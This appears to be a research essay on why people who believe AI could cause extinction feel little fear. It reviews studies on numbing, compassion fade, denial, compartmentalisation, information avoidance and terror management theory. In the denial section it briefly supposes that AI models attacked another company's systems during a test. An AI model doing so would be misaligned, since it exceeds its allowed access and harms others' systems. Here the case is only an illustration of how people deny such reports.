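Numbing is harder to distinguish from low perceived control than from low attention or low credence. Antinuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody would survive one. They thought about it for several minutes a day, and in some studies they were more worried and less hopeless than other people. Survivalists, who stocked shelters, thought war was likely and could not be prevented, but they expected to survive it and were not worried. Most Americans expected neither to prevent a war nor to survive one, and Fiske thought it was reasonable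 for them not to worry much. But Lifton thought numbing protected Hiroshima survivors from feeling helpless, so finding that calm people feel powerless supports both numbing and low perceived control as explanations.

*Public Expectations of War During the Cold War* examines a question that pollsters had asked Americans some 200 times since 1944, which was whether they expected another world war. Concern rose during crises and fell in quiet periods, which suggests that the public was not numb throughout the Cold War. Concern also rose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 33% of Americans were extremely concerned that November about a nuclear war within five years, up from 26% a year earlier.

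This rules out complete and permanent numbness, which Lifton never claimed. Even in 1982 he saw hope in growing public awareness of the danger. The older polls also asked what people expected, and a numbed person could see that war was becoming more likely without feeling any different. Still, the results suggest that most people followed the danger and relaxed when it seemed to recede. When asked, people also say they are worried. YouGov's *Most Democrats and one third of Republicans think it's likely the US will get into a nuclear war* reports that in late 2025, 46% of Americans thought a nuclear war involving the US was likely within ten years, and most were worried about experiencing one.

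### How to tell numbness from lack of interest

Researchers have seldom measured numbing in a way that could settle the argument. Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, mapped 256 articles published between 1987 and January 2024 and found only eight that used validated scales to measure feelings. They describe how Gwartney-Gibbs and Lach studied psychic numbing in 1991 by asking people whether nuclear war was generally considered a critical issue, whether they tried to learn about it, and whether they discussed or blocked their feelings about it. Only the part about blocking feelings comes close to what Lifton meant, since someone who finds the subject dull also won't read about it or discuss it.

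Another scale, by Chandler, measured "denial" with statements that were overly optimistic about people's capacity to deal with nuclear weapons. This scale has a worse problem, because it counts sincere optimists as being in denial. Good measures are still lacking. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Nuclear Risk Research Gap*, a researcher who recently took up the topic says her team could find no reliable or tested instruments.

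Clinical interviews probe people's feelings more deeply, and some therapists reported intense buried fear of nuclear war. But their patients were not typical of the population, and some had chosen a therapist known to be a peace activist. Fiske thought the essential study would be long interviews with a representative sample, but as far as she could tell, nobody had done it.

A better test would look for physical signs of fear in people who report none. A researcher could measure volunteers' heart rate and sweating while they read a plain account of how a nuclear war might start, then ask how they felt. For comparison, the same volunteers would also read about a danger they were known to fear and about something harmless. People who were suppressing fear might sweat while reading about the war but report feeling nothing. They might also skip the worst passages or change the subject afterwards.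 People who had simply not been paying attention to the danger would have no reason to avoid the account, and might well become openly worried after reading it. In people who thought war unlikely, fear should depend on whether the account made war seem more likely to them.

A strong bodily reaction would be good evidence of suppression, but its absence would not rule out numbing. In one experiment, researchers recorded brain waves while people watched a pin prick someone's body or a cotton bud touch it. Ordinary people's brains responded differently to the two, but physicians' brains did not. The researchers suggested that the physicians had unconsciously numbed their response over years of practice. If so, there was no hidden reaction left to detect. But people who react less to pain may also be more likely to become physicians. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers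 would have had to test the same people before and after medical training.

### Numbness about AI

Essayists have begun to use Lifton's ideas to explain calm about AI, but no study seems to have measured numbing about it. His theory is also harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. Americans in 1945 knew that the bomb had destroyed two cities, and they could later read what survivors had seen, so it was at least possible for them to take in the horror and then suppress it. No AI system has caused anything comparable, so someone who accepts the AI argument has probably never been overwhelmed by it.

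One part of Lifton's definition of numbing, "disinclination to feel", is broad enough to cover almost anybody who is calm about a serious danger, even someone who was never frightened. But used that broadly, the word only describes the calm and doesn't explain it. It seems better to keep "numb" for people who once reacted and no longer do, or who show signs of holding a reaction back. By that standard, most people who are calm about AI should not be called numb without further evidence. Traumatised people also tend to lose feeling across much of their lives, so someone who is untroubled by AI but dreads a biopsy result and cries at weddings has little in common with them.

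Repeated warnings might still wear down a fear that people once had. Powell, in a master's thesis on nuclear fear in the 1980s, notes that the public saw nuclear war as no more imminent after the last months of 1983, even though the television film *The Day After* and nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block out the sun, had received enormous attention. Powell wonders whether the public had reached a "saturation point". A simpler explanation is that the film and the theory were about how bad a war would be and gave people little reason to think one was closer.

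So far, there is no sign that the public's fear of AI is dulling. If it were, the share of Americans who worry about AI in daily life should have fallen, but it grew slowly between 2023 and 2025, according to the Rethink Priorities surveys. These are averages, and pollsters questioned different people each time, so those who had followed the subject longest could have become calmer while newcomers became more worried.

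Numbing best fits people who lay awake after first reading the argument in 2023 and feel nothing about it now, although their p(doom) hasn't changed. Some may have grown used to the warnings, as Lifton grew used to his interviews after the first few days, because they have heard so many and nothing terrible has followed. AI researchers who deal with the danger every day may be especially likely to get used to it. Others may be keeping the fear away, as Lifton thought the public did with the bomb. People who are used to the warnings should be able to read a new one to the end without discomfort, while people who are keeping fear away should be more likely to stop reading.

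## Why larger death tolls do not feel proportionally worse

Someone alarmed by the thought of a disaster that kills a million people may feel hardly more alarm at the thought of one that kills everybody. As a death toll rises, each additional death adds less to the concern people feel, an effect psychologists call psychophysical numbing. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1996) quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said that the sight of one man suffering moved him deeply, but that he could talk impersonally about the destruction of whole cities because he was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

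Psychophysical numbing differs from Lifton's psychic numbing, in which survivors stopped feeling because what they had seen overwhelmed them. Psychophysical numbing requires no trauma and can occur in someone reading a newspaper. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe it as closer to a limit of perception than to an emotional defence. They also think psychic numbing helps survivors and rescue workers cope, whereas psychophysical numbing may only lead people to make worse decisions.

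### A curve that flattens

The idea comes from research on the senses. In the nineteenth century Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that the stronger a stimulus already is, the more a researcher must add before anyone notices a change. Most people can tell one candle from two, but not a hundred from a hundred and one. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later fitted such judgements with a power function, which for deaths looks like this:

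v(N) = N^a

Here N is the number of deaths, v is how bad they feel, and a is between 0 and 1. If a were 1, twice as many deaths would feel twice as bad. If a is 0.5, v is the square root of N, so four times as many deaths feel twice as bad.

With a = 0.5, a million deaths score 1,000 on this scale and eight billion score about 89,400. Human extinction would feel about 89 times as bad as a million deaths, although it would kill 8,000 times as many people. The last million deaths would add between five and six to the score, compared with 1,000 for the first million.

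Nobody has measured the exponent a for human extinction, and how bad extinction would feel depends heavily on it. With a = 0.9, extinction would feel about 3,300 times as bad as a million deaths, and with a = 0.32 only about 18 times. The lower exponent comes from an earlier study of how people judge death tolls in wars, which Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues report. They add that participants judged a war with nine times as many deaths to be about three times as great, which would fit a = 0.5 better. But the insensitivity almost vanished when the researchers presented the same losses as deaths per day, so it depends partly on how people hear about the deaths.

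Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a curve of this shape central to prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) recalls that when he first saw the curve, he ran to tell Tversky it was terrible, because it meant that a life lost value when other lives were also at risk. He compares feeling to hearing, where an ear that can pick up a whisper in a quiet room cannot also respond in proportion to a jet engine.

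Olivola, in work published by the British Academy, suggests a different explanation: people judge a death toll by comparing it with others they have come across, and most deadly events kill few people. Suppose a woman can recall twenty disasters, eighteen of which killed fewer than a hundred people. A toll of 1,000 is worse than those eighteen, so a toll of a million can rank at most two places higher. If he is right, people in countries used to mass deaths should be better at telling large tolls apart. Extinction should also feel hardly worse than the worst disaster a person knows of, because they remember nothing that falls between the two.

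### Saving lives in large camps and small ones

Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues tested the idea during the refugee crisis after the 1994 Rwandan genocide. They asked 54 students to imagine being government officials choosing between aid programmes. Two of the programmes would each save 4,500 refugees from cholera by supplying clean water, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. Although most students understood that both would save the same number, 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger one.

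In a second study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 disease victims alive each day. They rated its benefit at 6.5 out of 8 on average for small camps and 4.5 for large ones, and were willing to send it 93% of the time to small camps and 59% to large ones. These figures exclude students who thought the plane would save more people in a small camp. The students were no more reluctant to help large camps that had almost no clean water than large camps that had nearly enough. This makes it hard to defend their preference by arguing that scarce water could start a riot in a huge camp or that disease would spread there again, since those risks should have made them most reluctant where water was scarcest.

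In the third study, 165 students decided how many lives a medical treatment must save to deserve $10 million. Nearly two-thirds required a treatment to save more lives if the disease killed more people. In that group, the median was 9,000 lives for a disease killing 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one killing 290,000. Another 28% named the same number whatever the disease, typically only 100. When the students later saw the treatments side by side, with the number of lives each would save, only about 16% still ranked them by the proportion of patients saved.

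These students were judging aid, so the results don't directly show how they felt about the deaths. Many also seem to have thought in proportions, and 4,500 people are a large share of a small camp but a "drop in the bucket" in a big one. Thinking this way should, if anything, make extinction from AI feel worse, because it would kill 100% of people.

Slovic sees the same insensitivity to rising death tolls among people who planned nuclear war. When the United States replaced atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs in its war plan, the expected death toll rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. According to Daniel Ellsberg, who worked with the planners, nobody had judged the increase necessary. Perhaps the planners could no longer feel the difference, but they may also have cared little about enemy deaths, however many there were. Ellsberg himself struggled to grasp a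 later figure of 600 million deaths, so he converted it into "a hundred Holocausts".

Scope neglect is the more general term for responding in much the same way to a problem whatever its size. It also affects what people say about extinction. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's very highest priority. The median answer was 20% among those who answered this question first, and 9.5% among those who had already answered the same question about a risk to a city of one million people.

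Thinking about the city evidently made extinction seem larger, but both groups gave extinction much the same priority when weighing it against health care, education and other public causes. In another experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent ten to fifteen minutes teaching people to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size. That did not raise the priority of extinction either. So correcting people's sense of scale may do little to change what they want done, though neither experiment measured fear.

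### Whether feeling can fall as numbers rise

Slovic goes beyond the flattening curve and argues that in many important cases, "the more who die, the less we care". Psychologists call this decline in feeling compassion fade, or compassion collapse when it is steep. His main experimental example is a study in which Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov showed Israelis either eight children who together needed $300,000 for cancer treatment or just one of those children, who needed the same sum. People gave much more for the single child. Slovic and his colleagues have since reported a decline that begins with the second child, and they suggest that people can't attend to two faces as closely as to one.

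He also cites the Rwandan genocide, which killed about 800,000 people in 100 days while other countries did little to stop it. This is weaker evidence, because governments had other reasons not to intervene, and nobody knows whether they would have intervened to save 8,000 people.

The identifiable victim effect, which is related to compassion fade, is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to victims described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) paid 121 people on a university campus $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter from the charity Save the Children. Some letters described Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and included her picture. Others gave figures, such as three million hungry children in Malawi. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the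 statistics.

Small and colleagues also told some participants about the effect before they gave. This lowered donations for Rokia to $1.36 and left donations for the statistical victims almost unchanged at $1.26. In another of their studies, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut donations from $2.38 to $1.43. They concluded that deliberate thought can weaken sympathy for one person but cannot create it for millions. However, in the first study, participants' ratings of how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt did not differ significantly between Rokia and the statistics. The study is therefore better evidence of how much people give than of how much they feel.

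It may not be good evidence about giving either. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, Maier and colleagues repeated the work in 2024 and found no effect. Their estimate was zero to three decimal places, and even at the top of its range, identifying the victim would explain only 0.3% of the differences between people. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) closely repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and found no support for the idea that a single identified victim draws more help.

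Researchers who pooled many studies have reached mixed conclusions. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on identifiable victims and found a tiny correlation of 0.05. Gilad Feldman, who took part in both failed replications, says the three most statistically powerful of these studies found almost no effect. One of them, with 12,802 people, had a correlation of 0.004. He adds that his group's reanalysis found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and that no effect remained after correcting for this. On compassion fade, *Helping one or helping many?*, which pools 41 studies with 13,259 people, does report a negative effect of group size, but selective publication could have biased that estimate too.

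Compassion fade may also vary between people. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* studied the effect with animal victims and found it only among people who were not environmentalists. If that holds for other causes, people who already care about a cause may be the least likely to show the effect.

There is much better evidence that people's concern levels off as death tolls rise than that it falls. Slovic can explain why extinction feels little worse than a smaller disaster if concern only levels off, but it would have to fall for him to explain why somebody might feel less about extinction than about a plane crash.

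### Damping a feeling before it starts

If people do sometimes feel less as the number of victims rises, they may be suppressing their feelings rather than reaching an emotional limit. Cameron and Payne (2011) argue in *Escaping Affect* that people do this because they expect the suffering of many to overwhelm them or cost them money.

In their first experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight children in Darfur, a region of Sudan at war. Half expected to be asked later how much they would donate, and the other half expected only to report their feelings. Students who did not expect the donation question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who expected it felt slightly less for eight, though that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

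The next experiment showed more about how the damping might work. Sixty students looked at one, four or eight children for a minute while moving a slider to show how upset they were. Cameron and Payne also measured how well each student could usually manage unpleasant emotions. Only the students who were good at this were less upset by larger groups. Their distress about eight children never rose much, rather than rising sharply and then falling, so they may not have noticed that they were limiting it.

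Cameron and Payne told some of 112 students to look at the children in a detached way and others to let themselves feel whatever came. The detached students were more upset by one child than by eight. For the others, the number of children made no significant difference.

These experiments were small, with about 30 students in each group in the first, and the first did not hold up in a much larger test. *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues, 2022) repeated it online with 1,177 Americans. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one whether or not they expected a request for money, and their mood also fell further after they saw eight. This result weakens an otherwise attractive explanation of calm about AI, that people might stop the fear before it begins because they sense that taking extinction to heart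 would be unbearable or would oblige them to change their job.

The original set-up may not have worked as intended, since about 59% of the people whom Hagman and colleagues had not told about a donation expected one anyway. But when the researchers divided participants by what they actually expected, they still found no sign of damping. The result also fits poorly with the rival explanation, which co-author Slovic favours, because feeling did not fall as numbers rose in any group. The researchers did not repeat the slider experiments, which are more interesting for AI.

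### Extinction and near-extinction

Several of these experiments compare one child with eight. The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a comparison much closer to the AI argument, and Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of it on the public in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants were then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. Anyone who chose the latter was treating extinction as uniquely bad, because it would end humanity's future as well as killing the people alive today.

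They also tried four other versions. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. In the third, they reminded participants of the long-term consequences, and in the fourth, survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future. The table shows the share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
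|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The low figures in the top row can't show whether feeling flattens as the death toll rises, because people would give the same answer either way. On the square-root curve, the first 6.4 billion deaths add 80,000 and the remaining 1.6 billion add only about 9,400. Someone who felt every death equally would also give that answer, since 6.4 billion is four times 1.6 billion.

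Schubert and colleagues think people feel so strongly for the victims that they concentrate on them and forget about the future, which is close to the opposite of numbness. The zebra and sterilisation versions support this, because more people thought about the loss of the species when there were fewer human deaths to focus on, although the rise in the sterilisation version was not quite statistically significant in the United States. The reminder worked without adding any deaths, which suggests that many people had simply not thought of the long-term argument, rather than rejected it.

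Some people do not think human extinction would be bad. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of American and 70% of Chinese participants said it would be bad if humanity died out within about a century. Most of the rest called it neither good nor bad, and between 6% and 9% called it good.

People devoted to reducing existential risk see extinction as far worse than a smaller disaster, although only 28 of them answered the plain version of the question. If some of them are calm about AI, it is probably not because they fail to grasp the scale.

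### Fear for oneself and one's family

Psychophysical numbing can explain why a person is little more upset to hear that AI might kill eight billion people than that it might kill one billion, but it cannot explain why they are not afraid of dying. Each additional death adds less feeling than the one before, so the first adds the most, and Slovic stresses that people feel strongly about one life or a few. The dead in an AI catastrophe would include the person imagining it and their children and parents. Even if the other deaths added little fear, they would not reduce it, so a 10% chance that everyone dies should be at least as frightening as a 10% chance that one's own family does.

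Only compassion fade, a drop in feeling as the number of victims rises, could explain why a man who thinks of "humanity" might lose sight of his own daughter. But the evidence for such a drop is poor, and it concerns compassion for strangers, as when students who were in no danger themselves looked at photographs from Darfur.

A researcher could test whether larger death tolls dull fear by describing an imaginary disease to two groups of parents. The researcher would tell one group that the disease has a one-in-ten chance of killing them and their children within ten years, and the other that it has the same chance of killing everyone on Earth, including them and their children. If the second group were less afraid, the size of the disaster would be distracting them from the danger to themselves and their children, which ought to frighten them most. If both groups were equally afraid, the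 number of deaths would not explain why people stay calm about AI.

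## Motivated reasoning, denial and compartmentalisation

The size of the death toll cannot explain why people who accept the AI argument are not afraid for themselves and their children. Perhaps they don't want to be afraid. People often call this motivated reasoning, but motivated reasoning is steered by what a person wants to conclude, so it would change their belief as well as their fear. A father who cannot bear the thought that AI might kill his children should end up thinking that it won't. His p(doom) and his fear would then both be low, leaving no belief-fear gap to explain.

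In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda described how people reach the conclusions they want. Students who hope to do well may remember more of their successes than their failures, or invent a theory about why their personality suits them to academic work. They feel objective because they don't notice what they have failed to remember. But Kunda thought people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and that strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike.

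Someone who has looked hard for a flaw in the argument for AI catastrophe and found none may be unable to reject its conclusion, so if they still want to stay calm, they have to find another way. They could turn their attention elsewhere, avoid picturing the catastrophe, or tell themselves that the danger is real but requires nothing of them. They might also prevent the fear from starting, as Cameron and Payne think people do with compassion. Kunda's review mostly leaves out research on what information people choose to look at, so it offers little evidence on whether any of this happens.

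Motivated reasoning could still play a part. Someone whose honest estimate of the risk would be 40% may talk themselves down to 10%, and then feel about as calm as 10% warrants. Their calm would look strange to an observer who thinks 40% is right, but the mistake would be in the estimate.

### Three kinds of denial

The sociologist Stanley Cohen studied how people respond to news of atrocities. His *States of Denial* (2001) distinguishes three kinds of denial by what a person denies. Suppose three people at an AI company hear that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems during a test.

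- One says that it never happened. This is literal denial, the claim that something did not occur or is not true.
- Another agrees that the models got into the systems but calls it a configuration fault rather than an attack. This is interpretive denial, in which a person accepts the facts but gives them a different meaning.
- The last agrees that it was an attack and that later models could do far worse, then says "What can one person do?" and orders lunch. This is implicatory denial, in which a person accepts a fact but refuses its emotional, moral or practical implications.

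Only the person ordering lunch accepts the catastrophe argument yet feels little fear. The other two have rejected part of the evidence, so their calm follows from what they believe.

Cohen warned that any of these statements may be justified. The attack might really have been a configuration fault, and there may be nothing one person can do. An observer must also know what a fact implies before calling a response to it implicatory denial. The implication is fairly clear in many of Cohen's cases, such as a charity's appeal for starving children, where a reader who can afford it could send money. It is much less clear how much fear a 10% chance of extinction calls for, or what an accountant with that p(doom) should do. The term fits best when people fall short of their own standards, for example when someone says they really ought to do something about AI and has forgotten by the evening.

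Cohen recognised this in himself. One winter night in Johannesburg, when he was twelve or thirteen, he saw an old Zulu watchman huddled over a charcoal fire outside the house. As he got into his warm bed he felt that something was wrong, but he almost certainly then fell asleep. For years afterwards his awareness of apartheid would "switch itself on or, more often, off", without his intending it.

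### Keeping a belief in its compartment

Cohen opens his book with a quotation from George Orwell about facts so unbearable that people habitually push them aside and do not let them "enter into logical processes". This is a good description of compartmentalisation, in which people keep a belief but don't let it affect their decisions.

Accepting the pleasant consequences of a belief but not the unpleasant ones is better evidence of compartmentalisation than failing to act on the belief. Failing to act is not enough, since some people forget, like Schwitzgebel's Ben, and others have good reason to carry on as before. Suppose a solicitor expects AI to do most office work within ten years. She has moved her savings into companies that make computer chips, but she is also urging her son to become a solicitor, and she snaps at her sister for asking what work he will find. If she were merely forgetful,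 her investments would probably have suffered as much as her advice. Her irritation also suggests compartmentalisation, since someone who had overlooked the problem might well have thanked her sister for mentioning it.

Researchers could look for this pattern by asking people who expect powerful AI soon about a dozen such decisions, some welcome and some not. Nobody seems to have published such a study, so the claim that people compartmentalise their beliefs about AI rests on anecdotes.

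### A warm winter in Norway

The American sociologist Kari Norgaard gives a much fuller account of people doing something similar with climate change. She lived in a rural community in western Norway that she calls Bygdaby, and did her fieldwork in 2000 and 2001, according to Hulme's *My 2011 ‘Climate Book of the Year’*. The winter was unusually warm. Snow came about two months late, the ski slopes opened on artificial snow, and the ice on the lake was too thin for fishing. People knew about global warming and told her they were concerned, but they spent their days thinking about more local and manageable things.

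In *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, Norgaard quotes several residents. Vigdis said she often got afraid, but that her fear went "very much up and down" with how much she thought about the subject. She found it depressing when she made herself consider that the seasons might disappear and the ice melt, but otherwise it did not enter her everyday life. Kjersti, who taught at the agricultural school, told Norgaard, "We live in one way, and we think in another," and called this a skill. Another resident held his hands in front of his eyes and said that people want to protect themselves a bit.

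*People want to protect themselves a little bit*, Norgaard's article on the same fieldwork, says that residents avoided the subject partly because it made them feel insecure, helpless and guilty, and partly because it threatened their sense of who they were. A review from the Society of Environmental Journalists lists some of the ways they coped. They valued stoicism, so they did not show messy feelings. They recycled diligently, had shopping to do and bills to pay, and could say that they were not as bad as the Americans. Norgaard thinks they learned from one another what to ignore, which makes their avoidance partly a herd effect.

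Vigdis's case is better evidence for avoidance than the polls on nuclear war. She accepted the danger, felt fear when she attended to it and felt little when she didn't. Her case shows how fear can depend on attention as well as belief, but not that she looked away on purpose. People also rarely think about subjects that don't upset them, such as their house insurance. The man with his hands over his eyes supports Norgaard's reading, but Norgaard chose which remarks to quote. In national surveys, the share of Norwegians who were very worried about global warming fell from 40% in 1989 to under 10% in 2001. The sociologist Ottar Hellevik suggested that people can't live for long with so bleak an outlook, though worry might also have faded because the subject was no longer new.

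The guilt may not carry over to AI. Norwegians drove cars and lived in a country made rich by oil, so they were partly responsible for climate change. A nurse who asks a chatbot for recipes has much less to feel guilty about. Staff at AI companies are more like the Norwegians, but they also have far more reason to think about the danger every day, so keeping it out of mind would take more effort.

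### Choosing not to know

People also avoid information directly. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) summarises earlier reviews, which describe avoidance as a way to put off information that would threaten a belief, cause unpleasant feelings or create an obligation.

Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang ran the classic experiment on obligation in 2007. Students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the fair split. Other students knew their own payments but not whether the $6 option was worse or better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% chose not to. Among those whose payments were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the fair split. Many people were evidently willing to be generous when they knew the facts but preferred not to know them.

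Investors also avoid information that could frighten them. Niklas Karlsson, George Loewenstein and Duane Seppi reported in 2009 that people checked the value of their investments less often when the stock market was falling or flat than when it was rising, a pattern they called the ostrich effect. These investors almost certainly knew the market was down, but they avoided the exact figure, which would have made their loss harder to ignore.

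Huntington's disease is a closer parallel to AI. It is incurable and fatal, and each child of someone who has it has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can settle the question years before symptoms appear, but few people at risk take it. Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey found in 2013 that untested people made decisions, such as when to retire, much as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. The untested were also too optimistic about their health, so part of their calm came from a changed belief, as Kunda would expect. Their behaviour also suggests that people can live with a very high risk by leaving it uncertain.

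No test can tell people whether AI will kill them, so anyone who wants to avoid bad news about AI has to do it article by article. If avoidance explains their calm, they should skip reports of AI systems misbehaving more often than equally alarming reports on other subjects, such as antibiotic resistance. Yet many people who give a high p(doom) seem to read about AI constantly. Avoidance more plausibly explains the calm of people who accepted the argument once and have hardly looked at it since.

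### Terror management theory

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, tries to explain how people keep the fear of death away. According to the theory, knowing that they will die could fill people with terror, but they hold it back by believing in their culture's picture of the world and feeling that they live up to its standards. A culture offers them either an afterlife or a part in something that will outlive them. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend their values more fiercely. Human extinction would be especially threatening, because it would also destroy the families, books and countries through which people hope to outlast their own deaths.

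Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, tested the idea on 22 US municipal judges, who set bail for a woman accused of prostitution in an invented case. Half of the judges first wrote about what would happen to them as they died and how the thought made them feel. They set bail at $455 on average, compared with $50 for the other judges. The two groups did not differ significantly on a mood questionnaire, so writing about death had apparently not made the judges more anxious. In a second experiment, with students, thinking about death raised bail only among those who disapproved of prostitution.

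If the theory is right, people might respond to the AI argument by clinging harder to their country, their career or their faith in progress, and feel no fear at all. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, but it has performed poorly in large tests. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a well-known 1994 experiment in 21 laboratories with 2,220 people. The original experiment found that Americans who had thought about their own death more strongly preferred a writer who praised the United States to one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues could not reproduce this, with or without help from the original researchers. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports similar failures with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, and Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report several more. In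 a comment published by the Center for Open Science, the Many Labs 4 team acknowledged that the effect might appear only in certain political climates or around catastrophes such as terrorist attacks, but said the field now needed a convincing demonstration of it.

Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, analysed at least 643 studies with several statistical methods, which often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious, and advised researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. At that size, a reminder of death would explain about 3% of the differences between people's responses. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) goes further and suggests that the review may finally discredit terror management theory.

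The theory also claims that people push thoughts of death away at first, so that the thoughts return only after a delay. This claim about attention matters more for explaining calm about AI. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested it with about 3,400 students in 22 laboratories. The students wrote about either their own death or dental pain. Some of them then completed fragments such as COFF_ _, which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than those who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people. Contrary to the theory, they produced more of these words straight away than after reading an unrelated article.

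Thinking about death brings related words to mind slightly more easily, and it may make some people a little more protective of their values. These findings fall far short of showing that people are calm about AI because they dread death. The experiments only reminded students and judges that they would die, which they already knew, rather than telling them about a new danger.

### What people might gain from staying calm

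Outsiders often suspect that money and status keep AI researchers calm. There is good evidence that having a stake in a question affects how people judge it. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave students the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned them to opposite sides, and offered a bonus for accurately guessing what a judge would award. The two sides' guesses differed by about $18,500 on average when students knew their side before reading the file, compared with about $7,000 when they learned it afterwards.

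PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, applies this kind of explanation to AI in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. It quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, on why he took so long to accept the danger. He said it was hard for his ego to accept that his life's work might be dangerous, and "I think that I didn't want to think too much about it." It also quotes the researcher Jeff Clune, who said that admitting to worry was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective". Neither remark describes someone who believed in the danger and felt calm, because Bengio's explains why he was slow to believe and Clune's explains why people would hide their fear.

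PauseAI's broader suggestion, that AI researchers deny the risk because admitting it would be painful, is conjecture. Some experts may also dismiss the danger because they have not studied the arguments, although they may have avoided studying them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems that are hard for people to check, only 15% agreed, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Hubinger puts the risk above 10% even though Anthropic pays him. If pay affects people in his position, it seems more likely to affect what they think they should do about the risk, such as whether to resign.

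Liking AI products could also make people want to believe they are safe. In one of Kunda's experiments, women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than other women by an article saying that caffeine was dangerous to women. Among men, coffee drinking made no such difference. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) offers a faint hint of a similar effect with AI. Americans expected people they knew well to use chatbots for writing messages much less than the general population does, possibly because they disliked the thought of a machine writing a friend's messages. But they may have known their friends' habits, and the study wasn't about catastrophe. Both results concern what people believe, so this motive, like the affect heuristic, does little to explain why people with a high p(doom) feel calm.

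There is better evidence that people look away because they feel helpless. In focus groups that John Immerwahr ran for the American Geophysical Union in the late 1990s, people said they cared deeply about global warming but saw no real solution. They disliked thinking or talking about it and kept steering the conversation towards more familiar subjects such as moral decline. This resembles what Norgaard heard in Norway. PauseAI says that people who take AI risk seriously can feel as powerless as someone with a terminal cancer diagnosis. That is plausible, but it is again only a campaigner's impression. Helplessness could also make people more afraid, at least at first. Psychologists who study frightening health messages have examined when it leads people to turn away.

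PauseAI also proposes that people deny the risk because they can't face their own deaths. This explanation has little experimental support, since the related terror management theory has done badly in large tests.

### Motives for believing in doom

People can also have motives for thinking that AI will kill everyone. Someone who has recently moved to a city where all their friends work on AI safety may want to fit in. Others may enjoy feeling that they live at the most important moment in history and are among the few who have noticed. Having a high p(doom) can also lead to podcast invitations. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, records one speaker who attributes talk of extinction to status anxiety among prominent men used to being the smartest people around, and another who calls it an error like those of religion. It also records the opposite charge, that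 researchers and institutions deny the risk because it unsettles them. Nobody appears to have measured how often either accusation is true.

The charge that people want to believe in doom fits the gap between belief and fear. A motive to feel safe should lower a person's p(doom), but a motive to belong or to matter could raise it without making the person more afraid. Such a person could easily say "20%" and still sleep well, much like people with "belief in belief". If this is common, people's estimates should fall when they leave a social circle that rewards high numbers, even if they have learned nothing new about AI. The charge can't be true of everyone. According to Clune, admitting to worry used to hurt people professionally, so those who admitted it then did so despite a motive to keep quiet.

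### What a motive can show

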